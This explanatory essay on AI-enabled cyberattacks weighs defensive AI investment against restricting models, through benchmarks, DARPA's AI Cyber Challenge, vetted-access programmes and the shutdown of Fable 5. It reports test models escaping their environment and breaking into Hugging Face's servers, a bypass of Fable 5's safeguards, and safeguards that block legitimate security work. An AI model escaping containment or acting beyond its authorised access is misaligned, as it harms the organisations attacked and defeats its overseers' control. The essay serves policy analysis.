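# AI-enabled cyberattacks: investing in defensive AI or restricting the models

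## How AI helps attackers and defenders, and the two answers to it

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or spy on a computer system without its owner's permission. Many attacks exploit a flaw in the system's software, and AI models that read and write code have become very good at finding such flaws. This skill helps both attackers and the defenders who repair the software. By June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was limiting some of its newest technology to selected customers because, it said, the technology could outperform human experts at finding and exploiting flaws (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*).

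Governments, companies and security professionals disagree about how to respond to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Many professionals want defenders to get better AI sooner. Others would withhold the most capable models, at least for a time or from most users.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a clinic lets patients see their appointments on a website. After logging in, a patient opens a page whose address ends in the appointment's number, say 4071. The programmer made the site check that the visitor has logged in but forgot to make it check that the appointment belongs to that visitor, so anyone with an account can change the number to 4072 and read a stranger's record.

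The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. A short script that counts upwards from 1 and saves every page is an *exploit*, a working program or procedure that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. The flaw is a *zero-day*, with no fix available, as long as the firm that wrote the booking software doesn't know about it. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here it might be a single line that compares the patient's name with the name on the appointment.

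Each clinic that uses the software remains vulnerable until it installs the published patch, and anyone can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and reaching users' machines.

### The steps of attack and defence

An attacker who wants the clinic's records has to find the missing check, write the script, run it against the clinic's server and copy the records out without setting off an alarm. Larger attacks take more steps. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes how the stages depend on one another and recur. An intruder may scout a network, get in, and then have to scout again from the inside. The defender also starts by finding the missing check, but the steps after that are different.

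| Attacker | Defender | What one model can do for both |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw | Finds a flaw | Read the code and point to the missing check |
| Builds an exploit | Verifies that the flaw is real | Write a script that triggers it |
| Delivers the exploit to a live target | Reports the flaw and writes a patch | Help each side, but with different tasks |
| Stays unnoticed | Installs the patch and watches for intruders | Help each side, but with different tasks |

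Attackers' and defenders' work overlaps almost completely in the first two rows. When Anthropic launched its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026, it conceded in a blog post, quoted in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, that "a great deal of advanced usage of AI models is dual use." In the lower rows, the two sides' work differs more. In Lohn's example, hiding inside a running process is not much like finding and stopping the process in which somebody hides, so a model's help to each side has to be measured separately.

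*BountyBench* (2025) was an early attempt to measure both attack and defence. It tested AI agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps, on 25 systems with real code and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. The tasks were to detect a new flaw, exploit a known one or patch a known one. With up to three attempts, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model patched 90% of the known flaws and exploited 47.5%. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at exploitation, with 67.5%. No agent scored above 12.5% at detection. These scores are long out of date, but the same general-purpose models carried out both the attacks and the repairs, depending on their instructions.

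*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and more realistic test of the defender's task. Agents received a whole codebase and a description of the threats it faced, but were not told what was wrong, where, or in how many places. A patch counted only if it blocked a working exploit and left the program's functions intact. The best agent produced such a patch in 67% of tasks on the first try and in 79% when it had four tries. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but finding the flaw is clearly no longer the obstacle it was in early 2025.

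The scoring rule in *CWE-bench* also explains why defenders want models that can attack. Someone has to try the exploit to know that the patch stops it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and treats thorough measurement of agents' attacking skills as the first step towards improving their defensive skills. If that is right, a model that refuses to write any exploit is less useful to the clinic's software supplier as well as to attackers.

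### One opening against all of them

Security professionals often say that the attacker has the easier job. The usual reason, given in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), is that an attacker can use any vulnerability the defender has missed, while the defender has to look for every one. Scholars discuss this in terms of the *offence-defence balance*, a term from military studies for how much each side must invest to prevail.

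In a thought experiment by Lohn, a strong defensive agent finds and closes a million likely ways in, while a weaker attacking agent finds only a thousand. The attacker still has an opening if any one of its thousand is not among the defender's million. How often that happens depends on how much the two searches overlap. If both agents draw at random from one large pool and the defender has closed 99.9% of it, each way in that the attacker finds has a one in a thousand chance of still being open. The chance that at least one of the thousand is open is then 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. If the defender closes 99.99% of the pool, the attacker still has a nearly 10% chance of finding an opening.

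Lohn contrasts this with a second case, in which the stronger agent finds every flaw the weaker one finds, and others too. The attacker then needs an agent at least as good as the defender's to succeed. Which case is closer to the truth matters a good deal for policy, because giving defenders a better model first helps much more if capable models mostly find the same flaws than if they find different ones. Defenders could then fix in advance the flaws that attackers' models would find later.

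A single flaw may not be enough for the attacker, either. The clinic's flaw gives immediate access to the records, and Heartbleed, a real vulnerability, similarly exposed the private data of users on many websites. More often, Lohn writes, an intruder has to get past a firewall, then antivirus software, then programs that monitor for odd behaviour, and a mistake at any of these can end the attack.

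The defender also owns the code, so the booking firm can run a model over its software and rewrite whatever looks weak before any clinic installs it. The security researcher Joshua Saxe emphasizes this advantage in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), and adds that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more of the chips that run AI. The difference is even greater inside a network. Lohn notes that a defender there can scan a gigabyte of software at leisure, while an intruder who tried would risk discovery. The advantage shrinks for open-source software, because anyone can download the code and search it on their own computer.

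Ownership helps less with software already in use. Hospitals and airlines cannot restart their systems whenever a patch appears, and approvals take time. A bad update can also do as much harm as an attack. In 2024 a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Lohn thinks AI would have an outsized effect if it made organisations more confident in new fixes or took over installing them. Lohn declines to give a single answer on which side AI favours and calls the study's assessments preliminary. That seems right, because the study covers eighteen separate arguments about advantage, and AI strengthens some and weakens others.

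### Investment, restriction and the mixture of the two

*Defensive AI investment* means giving money, computing credits, tools or model access to the people who protect systems. A government can pay for a contest, as the US defence research agency DARPA did with its AI Cyber Challenge. That contest was for *cyber reasoning systems*, programs that find and often fix vulnerabilities without human help. A company can give grants to researchers, or free use of its models to the volunteers who maintain open-source code.

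*Restriction* covers any rule or decision that withholds or delays a model, or limits who may use its hacking-related abilities. The mildest form is *safeguards*, where the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for misuse. The developer can also reserve the full model for vetted customers and sell everyone else a limited version, as Ortutay describes Anthropic doing with Mythos and its public counterpart Fable. It can also postpone a model's release or never release it. Governments can restrict models too. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, and ten days later an export directive barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's two newest models.

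All of this assumes that somebody controls the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has released its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot then recall the model or monitor how people use it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still have some effect on these models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

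Investment and restriction can be combined through *staged access*, which gives a capable model to vetted defenders first, and to others later or with stricter safeguards. The best-known case is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. This approach invests in defense while temporarily restricting everyone else's access. Its success depends on defenders finding and patching their flaws, and getting the patches installed, before attackers have an equivalent model.

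### The dispute over "intrusion software"

Many security professionals distrusted restrictions well before anyone proposed them for AI, and an episode involving the Wassenaar Arrangement did much to shape their view. The Arrangement is a group of states, 41 at the time, that agree on lists of arms and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members promise to require a licence for exporting anything listed. The group cannot bind them, and each member writes the controls into its own law.

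In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the controls to the Arab Spring, which had revealed that repressive governments were using commercial Western software to spy on dissidents. Campaigners pressed for action, and Britain and France negotiated the listing. It defined intrusion software, roughly, as software made to evade monitoring or defeat protections in order to extract data from a device or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered the platforms that deliver and command intrusion software and the "technology" for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The control on technology caused most of the trouble, because the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software is largely knowledge of how exploits work.

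The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, published the American draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, on 20 May 2015. It proposed to require a licence to export controlled items to every destination except Canada. These items included the products that companies use for *penetration testing*, which means attacking their own networks to find weaknesses, and unpublished research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation. The bureau would by default refuse a licence for anything with zero-day exploit capabilities. An American researcher who had found the clinic's missing check might have had to apply for a licence before sending the booking firm's engineers in Germany the script that proved it.

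The draft rule drew almost 300 comments, most of them critical. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected the company to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. They wrote that nobody should ever need a licence to report a bug and get it fixed. Bratus (2015), an academic security researcher at Dartmouth College, found the language overbroad and vague and expected the rules to directly affect their own research. According to the law firm Wiggin, professionals also pointed out that they prove a flaw with the same tools a hacker uses to exploit it. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned against the spyware trade, judged that the draft lacked clear protection for research.

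The government dropped the draft and asked the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement for new wording. It failed to persuade them in December 2016 but succeeded a year later. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (7 December 2017) lists the new notes and the definitions of "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". Technology exchanged for either purpose no longer needs a licence under the controls. A narrower phrase, "command and control", replaced the broad description of the delivery tools, and ordinary software updates became exempt. Katie Moussouris, a technical expert in the talks, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that paperwork under the old text could have delayed the response to WannaCry, a computer worm that spread in 2017, for days or weeks.

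The American rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the listing. They allow most exports without a licence unless the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission. The bureau finalised the text that May. According to the Federal Register (2022), some commenters still thought the exemptions too narrow, and the bureau replied that the control had never covered much of what worried them.

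The episode is limited evidence against restriction in general. The 2015 draft never came into force, so the damage to research was only predicted, partly by companies that the rule would have burdened. The rule was also unusually badly drafted. EFF, the digital-rights group, observed at the time that Britain had implemented the same agreement without trying to control exploits themselves or affecting vulnerability reporting. An export rule for emails and conversations is also less precise than a developer's control over a model on its own servers, where the developer can check who a customer is and close an account.

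AI models do raise one of the same difficulties. The negotiators found no technical line between a defender's exploit and an attacker's, so they eventually exempted knowledge based on why people share it. A model usually cannot determine why someone is requesting an exploit. Security professionals who remember 2015 therefore expect broad restrictions to affect them first. Moussouris was among those who called on the US government in June 2026 to lift its export directive, iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

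## The case for answering with better defensive AI

Many opponents of restriction want to get capable models to defenders before attackers learn to make full use of them. Saxe summarized the argument in a page of short points on 1 July 2026, writing that a new model is not obviously bad for safety, because the outcome depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast.

### Saxe's argument

Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers because of their numbers, their chips, their control of the code and their stronger motive to use it. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they like with traditional techniques, so AI changes little for them. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to try something new. Models that can help trick employees into giving up passwords have been available for a few years, but as of July 2026 Saxe saw no sign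 that attackers had completely changed how they work.

This reasoning fits skilled attackers better than unskilled ones. Someone who could not have broken into a clinic's booking system last year, but now can with a model's help, has gained a great deal. An organisation may also have a motive to adopt AI but lack the staff or money to do it.

Saxe also argues that withholding closed models hurts defenders more than attackers, because attackers have alternatives. Saxe estimates that open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can remove the open models' safety training and retrain them for hacking. Closed models are less useful for crime because their developers employ people to spot and block abuse. Saxe would make the hacking abilities of closed models widely available, but with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse.

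Saxe's wish for stronger American open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the point about monitoring, since Saxe admits that these models would help attackers in ways that go unmonitored. Without them, Saxe thinks, businesses in democracies would come to depend on Chinese models, which would be running commands on their servers. Saxe considers that risk far greater than the risk of helping attackers, but gives no estimate of either.

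Much of the work Saxe proposes is ordinary, with defenders using AI to fix the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as administration pages open to the internet, logins without a second factor and old software with known flaws. Administrators could fix most of these without a frontier model, so AI would mainly save them labour.

### What governments have asked for

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned jointly on 22 June 2026 that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. They told business leaders that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same. Most of their practical advice was not new: patch faster, expose fewer systems to the internet, deal with unsupported software and rehearse for a breach. They also wrote that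 having the most tools would not bring success. The agencies took no position on whether developers should withhold models, so their statement supports Saxe's urgency and the emphasis on basics, but not the opposition to restriction.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, had already committed national security agencies to making the most advanced models broadly available to their professionals "without delay". Agencies got 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public. Officials also had 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing facilities, including a range for testing AI systems, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, but gives no access to hospitals or volunteer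 maintainers.

Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, urged the government to follow through, citing a July incident. Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team had to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which required giving a model the intruder's commands and exploits. Safeguards on the commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and finished the job, which usually takes days, in hours.

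Ondrejka complains that the rules bind only defenders. Attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software, while American defenders must go through authorisation, procurement and audit. Ondrejka proposes verified access for defenders, and a test range with named owners, firm deadlines and the authority to buy. Ondrejka concedes that intruders can steal a verified user's credentials, and that the breach by itself proves nothing about military planning software. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells such software to military commands, an interest the article discloses. The breach does show that safeguards can obstruct a real investigation. Hugging Face could get around them because it had the skill and hardware to run a large model itself, and few clinics have either.

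### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the largest public test of defensive AI a decade after trying something similar in its Cyber Grand Challenge. In that earlier contest, seven machines spent more than eight hours attacking one another's software and patching their own, with no human help (DARPA, 2016). The organisers had written the software for the contest. A machine called Mayhem won its makers $2 million. Mike Walker, the programme's manager, hoped automation might one day "give the defense a chance at a fair fight".

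The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *SoK* from the teams' code, the organisers' data and discussions with both. Seven of 42 teams reached the final. The organisers took real open-source programs, such as curl, which transfers data, and Wireshark, which inspects network traffic, and planted flaws modelled on past ones. Over about 143 hours, the teams' systems had 12 hours to search each whole codebase they received and six hours to search each recent change to a codebase. Nobody could touch the systems during that time. Each team had $85,000 in cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits.

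A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. It earned up to one point for judging whether an outside bug report was genuine, and could gain or lose up to seven by linking its findings about the same flaw. Points for inputs, patches and judgements fell steadily to half their value by the deadline, so a patch submitted six hours into a 12-hour task was worth 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.

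The organisers also multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)<sup>4</sup>, where r is the share of accurate submissions. A team with half its submissions wrong lost only about 6% of its score. The organisers kept the penalty mild to encourage experiments, but a volunteer who has to read the inaccurate reports would probably want a harsher one.

### How the winning system worked

Atlantis, the winner, came from Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. It combined language models with *fuzzing*, an older technique in which a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Fuzzers are fast but use little information about what kinds of input the software accepts. If the software reaches a flaw only after opening a compressed file, or a PDF with a form inside it, random changes rarely produce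 an input that gets that far.

In Atlantis, language models read the code, worked out what input format it expected, and wrote short Python scripts to generate inputs, which the fuzzers then altered. When the fuzzers got stuck, the models wrote new inputs to get them past the obstacle. Other agents looked for suspicious passages in the code, discarded those that no input could reach, and tried to build inputs that reached the remaining passages and then triggered the suspected flaws. The fuzzers could use these agents' failed inputs as starting points.

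Atlantis had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch. To check each patch, the system rebuilt the program, reran the input that had triggered the bug, ran the project's own tests and used a model to check whether the patch dealt with the cause.

To measure how much the language models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on programs containing 63 planted flaws. The fuzzer found 34, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs. The contest systems together found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, a result the researchers attribute mainly to language models.

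Reliability mattered more for the ranking. Team Atlanta scored 393 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219, although its system stopped producing output after the third of seven phases. The system from third-placed Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, failed after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied only basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have finished in the top three. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, co-wrote the paper, but this conclusion does little to promote his team's technology.

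### What the systems found, and at what price

At the award ceremony, the contest's manager, Carney, gave the results on 70 planted flaws (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later corrected the total to 63.

| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first count | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
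| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

DARPA published the correction in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), citing "further review". Zhang and colleagues also count 63 flaws, after leaving out five unscored tasks for which the organisers had supplied no *harness*, the small program that passes test inputs to the code. If those tasks contained the other seven flaws, that would explain the difference, though Zhang and colleagues don't say so. The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of those they found. DARPA mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

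The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six in C. Later counts are higher. Zhang and colleagues list 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched, but many only crash a program or exhaust its memory. According to Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, specialists who handled the reports to maintainers reproduced 27, but some turned out not to be security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, for example, already warn users to expect errors of any kind.

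DARPA's figure of about $152 per successful task can make finding and fixing flaws look cheaper than it was. According to Carney's slides, a success could be a triggering input, a patch, a judgement on a bug report or a set of linked findings. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, which implies about 2,360 successes, but they found only 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, and patched 54 of them. That works out to about $5,000 per flaw found, or $6,600 per flaw patched.

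These averages include much duplicate work, since seven teams were searching the same code. One system produced more than 1,200 triggering inputs for a single planted flaw. A defender running one good system would probably pay less per flaw, and Trail of Bits came second after spending about $40,000. But the $359,000 leaves out two years of engineers' time and the contest's prizes, which DARPA (2024) put at $29.5 million. Even $5,000 may be good value, since companies pay outside researchers from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands for a flaw, though it is more than thirty times $152.

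### What the contest did not test

The organisers supplied harnesses and build tools for every scored task, so the systems never had to get unfamiliar software running on their own. A system also had to prove each flaw with an input that made the program behave abnormally, for instance by crashing. The clinic's missing check would be hard to prove that way, because the site runs normally while it shows a patient someone else's record.

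The contest also did not fully test whether patches were correct. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI agents patch the same flaws, and reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic tests. They rejected 38% of those from one agent and 46% of those from the other. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. In the contest itself, Team Atlanta's patch accuracy was 84% and Theori's was 32%.

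The rules also did not let teams attack each other's patches, as the machines in the 2016 contest had done. Each task ended with the patch, but a real defender still has to persuade a maintainer to accept it and users to install it.

### The tools after the contest

The rules required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, then set aside $1.4 million for teams that used the systems on important real-world programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by the time this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability in prize money alone.

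Maintainers' responses are better evidence than the number of flaws reported. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest. Woeste writes that maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta has reported 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. These results are useful because many other products contain this software.

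On *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, project manager Jeff Diecks recalled that some maintainers found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself by submitting an AI-written patch. The foundation's working group suggested that teams first open a report explaining the problem and how they found it, with the patch attached for consideration.

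### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI started its $1 million Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, awarding grants in increments of $10,000 as cash, model credits or equivalent support. It wanted defenders to benefit from AI "first and most", and it excluded offensive-security projects. Suggested projects included sorting through security incidents, and finding and automatically patching flaws in source code. OpenAI also wanted better ways to measure its models' cybersecurity capabilities.

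A year later, OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications. The original fund could have paid for no more than 100 grants of $10,000 each. The report described eight projects. A group at Boston University was trying to improve models' ability to find and fix flaws, and one at Santa Cruz was designing agents to respond to intruders. Three other projects were protecting AI systems themselves, for example against people who extract private training data. Although the fund was closed to offensive projects, it also supported researchers at MIT who were automating *red-teaming*, which means rehearsing attacks on a system with its owner's permission.

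By April 2026 OpenAI's commitment had grown to $10 million, all in credits for using its models. The first recipients named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and the research firms Calif and Trail of Bits. OpenAI had begun to favour teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

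None of the three announcements includes measured results, such as how many flaws the grantees fixed, how many patches maintainers accepted or how much faster anyone responded to an attack. Some of the research may well have been valuable, but the programme is evidence of demand and of OpenAI's intentions, not of an effect on security.

### Who can use the tools, and who sells them

Small organisations may be unable to use defensive AI even when it is free. The contest systems ran on clusters of cloud machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task. Zhang and colleagues note that individual developers need something cheap that runs on one computer. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits explained in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that the company has released a version of its system for laptops. That removes the hardware problem, but a small organisation still needs someone who can understand the findings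 and act on them.

Large organisations have also been slow to adopt defensive AI. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to its researcher Tyler Nighswander in May 2026. Some operators did not see how the systems would work in their environment, others thought their own staff were enough, and a few wanted the help but could not get permission. This counts against Saxe's expectation that the losing side will adopt quickly.

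Repairing software at the source is the best answer to this objection. Makers of industrial and medical equipment build open-source packages into their products, so one accepted patch can protect customers who have never heard of the contest. The clinic benefits without running a model if it installs the update. Installation takes 491 days on average in health care, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries, according to a deputy health secretary quoted in CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*.

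Many advocates also stand to gain commercially. Theori markets its system under the name Xint, Onebrief wants military customers, and OpenAI's credits bring security companies to its models. Trail of Bits gives its system away, but it receives those credits and competes for attention with the big developers. Its research director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude and find only trivial bugs.

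A commercial interest affects which claims deserve trust, but it doesn't make the argument for defensive AI wrong. The Five Eyes agencies, which sell nothing, also want defenders to use AI. Claims about patches can be checked, because anyone can look up the ones maintainers have accepted and see what they repaired. Claims about savings or prevented attacks need a comparison with defenders who didn't use the product, which neither DARPA's contest nor OpenAI's grants included.

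## The case for restricting the models, and the security community's reply

Supporters of restriction also want defenders to have capable models, but before attackers do. Much of the world's software still contains flaws that these models can find, and a general release would let attackers start looking for them at the same time as defenders.

### What a delay could achieve

A release is hard to undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but users keep any exploits they have already written with it. Delaying a release too long is easier to correct, although it also does harm if defenders could have used the model in the meantime.

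Fixing flaws also takes longer than finding them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), by June 2026 the bottleneck in security had become verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models find. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, quoted by CyberScoop, similarly concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

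Restriction is aimed largely at unskilled newcomers, whom Saxe's argument about skilled attackers leaves out.

A delay helps only if patches reach users before attackers have an equivalent model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Health-care organisations take 491 days on average to install a patch, so even a year's lead would be too short for many of them. A cloud company that updates its own servers could make much better use of that time.

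### Project Glasswing

Anthropic acted on this reasoning on 7 April 2026, when it announced that it had no plans to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

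Anthropic gave eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so they could search their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could scan open-source code as well as their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million *tokens*, or fragments of text, that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

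Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash: $2.5 million to the open-source security bodies Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits were worth 25 times as much. Credits can fund patches as well as searches for vulnerabilities, since the model writes code, but they don't pay volunteers for the hours they spend reviewing the results. In August, Anthropic announced a further $35 million for open-source security, also in credits.

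On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to choose 200 organisations, but Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

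A week later Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Fable's safeguards included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests, and any requests they blocked went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

This was a quick change. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards lacked much of that precision and blocked a good deal of harmless security work in order to catch dangerous requests.

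### How the vetting works

OpenAI took a more open approach. It launched its vetting programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By May, the public could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, while verified defenders got fewer refusals. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised work such as penetration testing. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable.

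OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference between model versions using a flaw that was already public. The standard model refused to write an exploit and offered a tool for checking whether a system was affected. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber prepared a test against a live target. Safeguards still block password theft, the spreading of malware and attacks on other people's systems, even for verified defenders.

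Anthropic moved towards a similar arrangement in October, when Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three.

| User | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | Public models, for work such as reviewing code and patching known flaws |
| Verified defenders | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals | Defense Access, open to individuals, with a decision in about two days |
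| Professional testers | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users |
| Testers of systems such as power grids | No separate level | Specialized Access, with up to 25 users and a review involving the US government |

These programmes let Anthropic and OpenAI decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets both companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell freely. The companies' warnings about those models may be right, but the warnings also serve as advertising.

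### The executive order on voluntary vetting

The US government at first left the decision to developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), combined investment with a mild form of staged access. It directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

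Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for the most capable models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualified. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

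### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, weeks before the scheme's deadline. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported to officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards.

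The next afternoon the government issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide that evening. Stanciuc reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models; earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

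Officials explained the decision mostly through the press. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites David Sacks, a White House adviser. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Other officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. One told Axios that no other model on the market had passed the level set by Mythos, and that the government wanted its own national security systems to be ready before any more models at that level came out. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had used the bypass, but they published no evidence, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter.

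Part of the government's case follows from Anthropic's own statements. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered stronger than any other model's. Anthropic also thought somebody would probably find a *universal jailbreak* eventually, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. An official who heard of a bypass two days after the release therefore had good reason to ask how many of those abilities it unlocked.

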